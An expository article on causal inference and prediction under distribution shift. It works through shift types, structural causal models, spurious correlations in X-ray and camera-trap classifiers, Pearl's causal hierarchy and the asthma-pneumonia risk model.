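# Causal inference and machine learning: prediction when the environment changes

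## Prediction, causation and changing environments

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It is typically used to work out how changing one quantity would affect another, such as whether a different drug would help patients live longer or whether a higher tobacco tax would reduce lung cancer. Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data. One of its main uses is prediction, such as estimating from a scan the chance that a patient has a tumour. Accurate prediction seems to require only a strong correlation, not knowledge of what produced it.

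That reasoning holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones. It is less safe when a hospital adopts a model fitted to another hospital's records, or when a bank scores this year's applicants with a model fitted to last year's. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) argues that causes then matter even to people with no interest in explanation, that causal considerations can improve predictions, and that the causal relationship is the solution to a certain kind of prediction problem.

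### Learning from one distribution

The standard theory of prediction starts from pairs of an input X (a patient's age, symptoms and test results, for instance) and a target or label Y (whether the patient has the disease). As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set it out, there is some joint probability distribution P that generates these pairs, and the aim is a function f that guesses Y from X. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. In classification the loss is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical targets it is often the squared difference between guess and truth. The risk of f is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

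R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The modeller cannot compute this quantity because P is unknown. The modeller does have a sample of n training pairs, and the average loss on that sample is the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from those under consideration. When the data come from several sources, ERM pools them without using the source of each pair. Most ordinary training of predictive models is some version of ERM.

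Low error on the sample is useful only if it indicates low error on new cases. In the theory, this inference requires the training pairs to be independent draws from P, and P to stay fixed, but P can have any shape. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence a safe assumption for handwritten digits from many writers, but a badly wrong one for drug discovery, where chemists have hand-picked the compounds with known labels, so these do not represent the compounds still to be tested.

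The usual check on a trained model does not expose a failure of this assumption. A modeller shuffles the data, trains on one part and measures the error on the rest. Shuffling gives both parts the same distribution, so the measured error is a valid estimate of risk under P but not under any other distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar writers. The mixing also removed the evidence of how the data vary from one writer to the next.

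### Environments and how they differ

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one year, one research study, or one hospital in one year. Many machine-learning papers call this a "domain". Bühlmann's examples are data from ten known countries and economic data split into consecutive blocks of time. In both cases, the environments in the data are a small part of a larger set that includes all other countries or all future periods. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is applied to. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well despite such a shift.

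A joint distribution can change in more than one way. It factors as P(X)P(Y|X), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of the target given the inputs, and equally well as P(Y)P(X|Y). The usual names for shifts follow from asking which factor moves. The medical examples here come from Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*:

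- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients meets an older population.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at the second hospital but produces the same symptoms there.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), as when a revised treatment protocol alters the outcomes of patients with the same recorded features.

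These shifts call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome does not change, so a model that captured it correctly is still correct. If the model is too simple to capture it everywhere, the common remedy, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes, is to weight each training case by how much more frequent such cases are in the new environment. This works only where the training data contain such cases, so weighting cannot provide information about patients over eighty if the dataset has none.

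Label shift changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose that 90% of people with a disease show some finding on a scan, and 10% of people without it do. Where one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with the finding has a 50% chance of being ill. Where one in a hundred has it, the chance falls to about 8%, although the disease looks the same on the scan. The change follows Bayes' rule, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. There is no such formula for concept shift in general. When two hospitals apply different definitions to the same image, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the definitions differ, and someone may have to relabel the data.

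The categories also do not always apply cleanly. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the standard definition of concept shift fails when the training and target inputs do not overlap. One cannot compare P(Y|X) in two places for a kind of patient who appears in only one of them. According to Butler and colleagues, shifts in healthcare usually involve several factors at once. Often the reason is an unrecorded common cause of X and Y, such as deprivation. If deprivation is more widespread in the new city, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together, even if deprivation affects each individual just as before. For much the same reason, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping the requirement of a constant P(Y|X) from the definition of covariate shift.

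Several of these repairs require knowing the mix of inputs or the prevalence of the disease in the new environment. Researchers therefore distinguish two problems by whether the modeller has data from this target environment. In domain adaptation, the modeller has some, usually inputs without labels, and can use them to adjust the model. In domain generalisation, the modeller has none and must choose a predictor using only data from one or more training environments. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth and Moraffah, 2022) treats access to target data as the key difference between the two.

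Unlabelled data from the new environment can be very useful. Under label shift, for example, a modeller can estimate the new prevalence from how often the old model predicts each label and that model's known error rates. But adapting the model is not always possible. Butler and colleagues mention privacy law, since a retrained model might memorise personal information, and the cost of retraining at every site. A model also can't be adapted in advance to next year's conditions, because nobody has data from next year. Domain generalisation is harder than adaptation because it uses no data from the new environment. It requires some reason to expect that part of what held in the training environments will hold in the new one.

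### Structural causal models and interventions

The statistical names for shifts identify which distribution changed but not why. Butler and colleagues give an invented example in which a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. The distribution of inputs visibly differs between the hospitals, so investigators reweight the data, but the model hardly improves. It fails because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements, but the investigators need a description of how the data arise to find that out.

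A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. Castro and colleagues call A a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values, while everything else stays constant, changes the likelihood of B. The direct causes of a variable are called its causal parents, and each equation is called a mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children, and in the models considered here it contains no loops.

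A graph with three variables is enough to show how this works. Butler and colleagues use smoking, lung cancer and weight loss. Leaving out other influences such as age and occupation, the graph is

smoking (S) → lung cancer (Y) → weight loss (W)

Treat each variable as a numerical score, and borrow the equations of a small example in Arjovsky and colleagues, with every noise term having mean 0 and variance 1:

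S ← noise

Y ← S + noise

W ← Y + noise

The arrow in each equation means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. An equals sign would suggest that the equation could be rearranged, but making people lose weight does not make them smoke. The target Y has a single causal parent, S. Weight loss is an anticausal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of the target. It predicts Y better than smoking does, with a correlation of about 0.82 against 0.71, and ERM will use it.

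Whether an input is a cause or an effect depends on the target. Castro and colleagues compare two labels for the same photograph of a skin lesion. A biopsy result reflects the disease, which also shaped the lesion's appearance, so predicting the result from the photograph means reasoning from effect to cause. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, the photograph is a cause of the label, because editing it could change the verdict.

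An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a clinic stops weighing its patients and its software records zero weight loss for everyone. The third equation becomes W ← 0. Smoking and cancer are unaffected, but recorded weight loss is no longer related to cancer. An intervention on S would have wider effects, because Y depends on S and W depends on Y. In either case, the altered equations generate data with a new joint distribution, which is a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two subjects in this way, with each intervention on the same underlying model yielding one environment.

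An intervention in this sense does not have to be deliberate or part of an experiment. A new scanner counts, and so does a change of policy. In Butler and colleagues' example, a health service extends lung cancer screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked. Doctors find some cancers earlier, when patients are less ill, so the average weight loss among diagnosed patients changes. Their graph shows this as a single arrow from screening policy to weight loss. The assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged is called modularity. It is a substantive claim about the world, and a real change of hospital may well violate it.

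### Average risk and worst-case risk

With several environments, a predictor no longer has one risk. It has a risk in each environment e:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)]

where X^e and Y^e follow the distribution of that environment. To compare two predictors one must reduce these numbers to one. ERM on pooled data does it by averaging, with each environment counting in proportion to its share of the data. The alternative is worst-case risk, the highest risk the predictor has in any environment of a stated set 𝓔:

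R_worst(f) = max over e in 𝓔 of R^e(f)

The two can rank predictors differently, as the smoking example shows. Fitting a model to the original equations by least squares, using both inputs, gives the all-features predictor ½S + ½W. The causal predictor, which uses only causes of the target, is S. We can then keep both predictors fixed and calculate their expected squared error in three environments: the original one, one where wider screening has halved the effect of cancer on weight loss (an invented figure), and the clinic that enters zero for everybody.

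| Environment | All-features predictor | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Original: W ← Y + noise | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wider screening: W ← ½Y + noise | 0.875 | 1 |
| Weight not recorded: W ← 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 0.875 | 1 |
| Worst of the three | 1.25 | 1 |

The all-features predictor is the better choice for someone who expects to work in all three settings equally often and cares about total error, while the causal predictor is better for someone who must guarantee a level of performance at every site. The causal predictor's error stays constant across settings, but in the original environment it is twice that of the all-features predictor.

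The result also depends heavily on the set 𝓔. If the clinic that records no weights is removed, the all-features predictor does better on both measures. If the set is enlarged so that W can take any constant value c, the all-features predictor's risk becomes 1.25 + c²/4, which has no upper limit. Arjovsky and colleagues use a very large set of this kind. It allows any change to the mechanisms of the inputs, but for the target it allows only a bounded change in the noise. Some restriction on the target's mechanism is necessary, because no predictor could have a guarantee if the way Y depends on its causes could change arbitrarily.

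Minimizing the maximum risk over a large set of environments can be too cautious for practical use, since one far-fetched environment may determine that maximum. As a compromise, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes treating environments as random draws and requiring the risk to stay below some level with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This requires a distribution over environments, which is hard to justify when the data contain only four hospitals. Butler and colleagues number their environments but assign them no probabilities.

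Each of these measures refers to environments that are missing from the data. In Bühlmann's formulation, the task is to predict well across a large set of possible environments using data from only a few of them. This is impossible, however much data those few provide, without an assumption about how the other environments relate to them. A causal model is one source of such assumptions, but it may be more than prediction requires. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Wit, 2026) treats stable prediction as one goal and causality as a stronger property that needs additional assumptions about what stays invariant. Researchers in causal inference and machine learning have thus come from different starting points to the question of which learned relationships one can rely on in an environment that nobody has sampled.

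## How learned correlations fail in new environments

In a standard example of a correlation that does not last, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine training a neural network (a flexible model with many adjustable numbers, or weights) to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The network achieves a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

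The correlation between grass and cows is real in the training photographs, but it is spurious in the sense that its strength or sign changes between environments. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a similar case involving a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its five most confident tags for either of two pictures of cows by the sea.

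### Where such correlations come from

Biased selection of examples can create correlations that don't hold elsewhere. If a collector keeps only pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, the background identifies the animal perfectly within the collection, even if it doesn't outside it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers accidentally created a similar bias by taking chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. Any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, then separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe this as close to the worst possible case.

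A learned correlation can also fail in a new environment when it comes from a hidden common cause. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The severity of a patient's illness therefore affects which machine is used and is also related to the chance of pneumonia. As a result, signs of a portable machine in the image predict pneumonia, even though the machine doesn't cause it. If a hospital started using portable machines for everybody, the correlation would weaken or disappear.

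Inputs caused by the target can also be unreliable. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which appears in many of the X-rays that show the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It might then miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet been treated.

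Some effects of the target are less fragile than this. The shadow that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray is also an effect of the disease, and a model that reads X-rays has little other evidence to use. The chest tube is less dependable because it reflects a treatment decision, which varies with the department and with how long ago the patient arrived.

### Why ERM keeps them

Under squared error, the predictor with the lowest possible risk is the conditional mean E[Y|X], the average target among cases with the same inputs. If an input carries information about this average that the other inputs lack, leaving it out raises the risk. ERM approximates the conditional mean of the pooled training data, so it tends to use such an input whether or not the input will still be informative later.

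In Arjovsky and colleagues' illustration, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. Suppose also (these details are invented) that camels stand on sand in the same proportions, that the dataset has the same number of photographs of each animal from each country, and that many photographs are so blurred that a rule based on the animal's shape is right only 80% of the time. A rule based on the background is right for 85% of the pooled photographs. If the two cues err independently, the best rule that uses both follows the background whenever they disagree, so it is also right 85% of the time. In a third country where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual background, this rule is right 20% of the time, while shape alone is still right 80% of the time. More photographs from the first two countries would not help, since they would only be used to estimate the 85%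 more precisely.

The gain in training error from an unreliable input can be very large. In the smoking example of the previous section, every noise term had variance 1, and the least-squares predictor gave smoking and weight loss a weight of ½ each. Arjovsky and colleagues study a more general version, in which the variance of the cause and the variance of the target's noise are both σ², while the noise in the effect keeps variance 1. The least-squares weights are then

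1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect.

The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. With equal amounts of data from both, ERM puts a weight of 1/16 on smoking and 15/16 on weight loss. Its mean squared error on this data is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the predictor that uses smoking alone, so anyone choosing between them by training error would choose the ERM predictor.

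In an environment with σ² = 0.1, the ERM predictor has an error of about 0.88, almost nine times the error of 0.1 from using smoking alone. The ERM predictor does no worse here than it did in training. Cancer also produces weight loss in the same way in all three environments. However, the best weight to put on an effect depends on the noise in other equations as well as its own, so it can change even when the effect's mechanism stays the same.

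### Simple features and underspecification

In these examples the unreliable input added information. Training may also favour an unreliable input that adds nothing to what a stable feature already provides. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A feature that is easy to learn can remove most of the error before the network has come to rely much on a harder one. The small error that remains then causes only small adjustments towards the harder feature. This tendency to favour easier features is usually called simplicity bias. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, list it alongside biased datasets as a reason why models rely on spurious correlations.

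A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let Y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Suppose that the animal's shape gives a signal s = Y, and that the background, which fills most of the picture, gives a stronger signal b = 3Y. Both are perfect predictors in the training data. The model's prediction is

Ŷ = w₁s + w₂b

and any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give zero training error. One solution is to use only shape, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent from w₁ = w₂ = 0 does not find it. The weight on the background grows three times as fast as the weight on shape, and training stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. For a cow on sand, s is 1 and b is −3, so the prediction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model's answer is "camel".

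The example also illustrates underspecification, where many models have the same error on training and held-out data but behave differently after a shift. Here the initial weights determine which model training produces. Starting from w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = −0.2, training ends at 0.7 and 0.1, and the prediction for a cow on sand is 0.4, which means "cow". Comparing the two models on new photographs from the training countries would show no difference.

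In this toy model, an easy feature is one with a large signal. In a real network, which features are easy also depends on the network's design and any earlier training, and is hard to know in advance. DeGrave and colleagues trained two simpler models on the COVID-19 X-rays to see whether they would generalise better than a large network. One was a logistic regression on image features that a network had learned from everyday photographs. The simpler models lost at least as much performance on new data, which is some indirect evidence that the misleading cues were easy to find. The team also created and audited hundreds of models. They explained in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that randomness in training means one set of instructions can lead to "a whole range of models".

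### Animals in front of unfamiliar cameras

Camera traps provide a fairly clean test of the cow-and-camel problem. They are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so each one photographs many animals against nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on images from ten sites, then tested them on images from other days at those sites and on images from nine sites not used in training. All the sites were in one region, so the species were the same, and the overall mix of animals was similar at the seen and unseen sites. The two groups of sites differed mainly in their surroundings, lighting and cameras.

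*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on images from the same dataset. Two of these models are CLIP with a new final layer and WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera-trap images. CLIP is a network that learned from a large collection of images with text descriptions. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The shift gap is accuracy in the new environment minus accuracy in the training environments, so a negative gap means accuracy was lower in the new environment.

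| Study and model | Error at seen sites | Error at unseen sites | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, full images | 19.1% | 41.0% | −22.0 points |
| Beery and colleagues, images cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | −11.4 points |
| Santamaria and colleagues, CLIP with new final layer, cropped | 21.9% | 32.8% | −10.9 points |
| Santamaria and colleagues, WildCLIP, cropped | 8.3% | 15.5% | −7.2 points |

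Cropping the 2018 images roughly halved the gap, which suggests that the background accounted for much of it. The error at unseen sites was still more than twice the error at seen sites. Cropped images still include the lighting, the camera's angle and some of the background, any of which might explain the remaining gap.

Both newer models lose less accuracy at unseen sites than the 2018 network did on cropped images. CLIP with a new final layer loses only slightly less, however, and its error is higher than the 2018 network's at both seen and unseen sites. WildCLIP makes fewer errors than the 2018 network at unseen sites, but its error there is still nearly double its error at seen sites. Comparisons between the two studies are rough because Santamaria and colleagues filtered the images differently. Their models are small by 2026 standards, so larger ones may do better.

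Santamaria and colleagues also report a much larger drop. CLIP with a small trained add-on, or adapter, correctly identified 84.8% of animals in photographs from the Serengeti, where it had been trained, but only 16.2% at one group of sites in the American dataset. Much of this drop could be due to the change of species, since the African data have 46 classes and the American data 16, many of them different. CLIP before any training on the African images is a more informative baseline. It scored 34.7% at the same American sites, so the African training had made the model considerably worse there.

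### X-ray models that identify the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model trained on data from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those institutions, but 0.815 on patients from a third hospital network in Indiana.

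The team trained another network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated images taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

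Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was very useful for predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Scoring each patient by the hospital's pneumonia prevalence, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

When the researchers tested the network on each training hospital separately, so that the hospital's identity could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its result in Indiana was as good as these, so the drop from 0.931 does not show that it was worse at reading lungs there. The figure of 0.931 was a poor guide to the network's diagnostic ability anywhere.

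A second experiment offers better evidence of harm. It used several training sets, each with equal numbers of patients from the two institutions and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the institutions. When both institutions had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on internal data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Across the training sets, models with higher internal AUCs tended to have lower AUCs in Indiana. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its two figures are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap.

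The COVID-19 models could use an even stronger cue, because their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the common approach with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The gap remained when the team counted only positive cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, a check they made because "positive" in the Spanish data also covered infected patients with normal-looking lungs. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

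Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on internal data and poorly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* is more encouraging about careful curation. It used networks that test for particular shortcuts, and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was a public version of the Spanish COVID-19 data. The three curated datasets may still contain other shortcuts, such as the markers.

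### When correlations transfer

Purely correlational prediction can also work well in a new environment. Suppose that the only change is a covariate shift, which leaves P(Y|X) as it was, and that the training data cover all the inputs that occur there. The conditional mean f*(x) = E[Y|X = x] is then the best predictor in both environments under squared error, whether the inputs are causes of the target, effects of it or neither. A learned predictor f that is close to f* in training will also be close to it in the new environment, as long as no kind of input becomes too much more common. If none is more than C times as frequent as in training, then

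E_new[(f(X) − f*(X))²] ≤ C · E_train[(f(X) − f*(X))²]

because each squared difference counts at most C times as much in the new average. If a group of patients grows from 2% to 20% of the total, C is at least 10. The avoidable error could then be ten times larger, but more training data of the same kind would reduce it. If the new environment has patients of a kind that never appeared in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee is lost.

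Zech and colleagues' networks trained on data from a single institution showed no significant loss of performance in Indiana, and neither did the one trained on data with equal pneumonia rates, although Indiana's 39 cases might be too few to reveal a moderate loss.

A model can perform well in new hospitals without having learned to detect COVID-19, because some shortcuts exist in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could determine a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even in hospitals they had not been trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model can use it and still pass an external test.

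When the conditions for transfer fail, unlabelled data from the new environment may not be enough to repair the model. In pseudo-labelling, a common method, the old model labels the new cases and the modeller retrains on those labels. If the old model labels cows on sand as camels, retraining will reinforce the error. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, name two common situations in which such methods struggle: spurious correlations in the training data and a shortage of data from the new environment.

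Whether P(Y|X) is stable depends on what X contains. A sharp photograph clearly shows the animal, so the probability of "cow" given the whole photograph hardly differs between countries, even though the probability given the background alone does. A classifier that fails on cows at the beach does so because it saw too few such photographs and training happened to favour the background, and enough photographs of cows on sand could correct it. A faint shadow on an X-ray, however, leaves real doubt about the diagnosis. As with any label shift, the right prediction depends on how common pneumonia is at the hospital, and that rate can't be learned from another hospital's images, however many there are.

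## The causal critique of purely correlational prediction

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) argues that a system that learns only statistical relationships cannot work out the effects of actions, however much data it has. He argues that this also prevents it from coping reliably with changed environments.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

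Pearl sorts questions into three levels.

| Level | Example | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y \| x) | Probability of y among cases where X happens to be x |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y \| do(x)) | Probability of y if someone sets X to x |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Probability that Y would have been y under x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′ |

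Sales records can show an association, such as that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they are not enough to predict what will happen if a shop doubles its prices. Even if the records include earlier price rises, the shop may have raised prices then because of a shortage, when customers had fewer alternatives. Pearl notes that the old figures could be used to predict the effect of the new prices only if market conditions were exactly the same.

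His general rule is that answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold. Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered, because nobody can give a drug to a group of patients and also see how the same patients would have fared without it.

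Pearl places deep learning, the training of large neural networks, at the level of association, alongside textbook curve fitting. A common objection is that deep learning, unlike curve fitting, tries to avoid matching the data too closely. Pearl replies that a system stays at the level of association whatever property of the observed data it optimises, as long as it uses nothing from outside those data. His criticism is therefore about the information a system uses, and such a system could still be an excellent predictor.

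### Two models with the same data

Two small models show why more data would not help. In both, U is a fair coin that nobody observes.

Model A: X ← U, Y ← X

Model B: X ← U, Y ← U

In model A, Y copies X. In model B, the hidden coin sets both.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |

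Both models give the observed data the same distribution, so no analysis of those data can tell the models apart. The data still limit the possible values of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). In half of all cases X and Y are both already 1, and setting X to 1 changes nothing in those cases, so the probability must be at least 1/2. Models A and B give the lowest and highest possible values.

The example also applies to prediction in a new environment. The rule "guess that Y equals X" is always right under both models, and it remains so if the new environment only biases the hidden coin. But if X comes from a separate coin toss there, the rule is still always right under model A and is right only half the time under model B. The training data cannot show whether the rule would still work after this change. Pearl likewise argues that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, since associations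 alone do not identify which mechanisms have changed.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that the difficulty is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers all structural causal models with a given finite set of observed variables and no loops. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on all lower-level probabilities also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of containing one.

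Every model, without exception, shares its observational distribution with another model in which interventions have different effects. In the proof, when the observed variables depend on one another, this second model is built like model B, with a single hidden variable that determines all of them.

Observations and experiments together rarely determine every counterfactual about a model, though they do for Model A. A more typical case, close to one that Bareinboim and colleagues discuss, is a drug trial in which half the treated patients recover, as do half the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The trial would give the same results either way, but a treated patient who died would have died without the drug in the first case and recovered without it in the second.

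### What assumptions add

The theorem shows that observational data are not enough to learn about causes without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of the research in their field is about which assumptions make such learning possible.

A hypothetical drug in the same work shows how much an assumption can contribute. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people have hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the others. It helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, because most of the treated patients are resistant. The drug therefore appears to work very well, but only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took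 it, compared with 40% if no one did.

Resistance is not in the records, but hypertension is. Suppose the analyst knows that resistance affects prescribing only through hypertension. The effect of the drug can then be calculated from the ordinary records with a formula that Pearl uses as an illustration:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is the patient's hypertension status. The formula compares treated and untreated patients within each group, then weights the groups by their share of the population. Bareinboim and colleagues' equations give these survival rates:

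| | With hypertension (24% of patients) | Without hypertension (76%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 100% | 1.6% | 25% |
| No drug | 70% | 30.7% | 40% |

The weighted averages match the true effects of giving the drug to everyone or to no one. A neural network could estimate the entries, and Pearl considers this kind of estimation deep learning's greatest strength. But the decision to adjust for hypertension comes from the causal graph. In Pearl's own three-variable example, the data cannot test the graph's assumptions, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the analyst's knowledge of how the treatment was assigned. Counterfactual questions generally require more than a graph. Bareinboim and colleagues use the full equations to calculate that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug.

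### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, an accurate prediction could have led to a dangerous decision about pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which of these patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

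The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. In slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital using the model to decide admissions might have sent asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care.

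Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks for asthma too, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive treatment.

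Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to the project's records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It again gave asthma a negative risk score. It also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They suggested deleting such terms or having experts redraw them. Deleting the asthma term may not be enough, since wheezing is also an input and could carry some of the same information. To redraw the asthma term, an expert would need to know what would happen to asthmatic patients at home, which is causal knowledge from outside the dataset.

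Critics of correlational prediction often run together two complaints that the asthma case helps to separate. One is that such models fail under distribution shift. The other is that they cannot answer questions about action. The asthma prediction had the second fault without the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die under usual care and 20% would die if sent home:

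P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.20

A hospital that kept its admission policy and wanted only to forecast next month's deaths should use the 5%, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 20%. More records from the same hospital would do little to help estimate the 20% if almost no asthmatic patients were treated at home. A trial that sent some of them home at random would provide the estimate, but as Caruana notes, collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical.

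Fixing one fault may leave the other in place. If hospitals in ten countries all send asthmatic patients to intensive care, the link between asthma and survival could be equally strong in all ten. A method that searches for stable relationships would then keep that link, and the model might predict well in an eleventh country but still lead to bad decisions about whom to admit. Conversely, a randomised trial can measure a treatment's effect at one hospital, but the effect may be different at a hospital with older patients.

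The complaints are easy to confuse because acting on a prediction can cause a shift. Once doctors start sending asthmatic patients home, the mechanism that determines their care changes and the old death rate no longer applies. Predicting that policy's effect means predicting in an environment where one mechanism has been replaced.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) takes the critique further than this connection justifies. It attributes both failure under shift and the false statements of language models to "causal blindness", and states a theorem that any predictor using a feature with an unstable relationship to the target has a higher worst-case risk than the causal predictor. The earlier example of smoking, lung cancer and weight loss contradicts this theorem. If environments differ only in how much people smoke, the relationship between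 weight loss alone and cancer changes across them. Yet the predictor that uses both smoking and weight loss has an expected squared error of 0.5 in every environment, compared with 1 for smoking alone.

### When a forecast is enough

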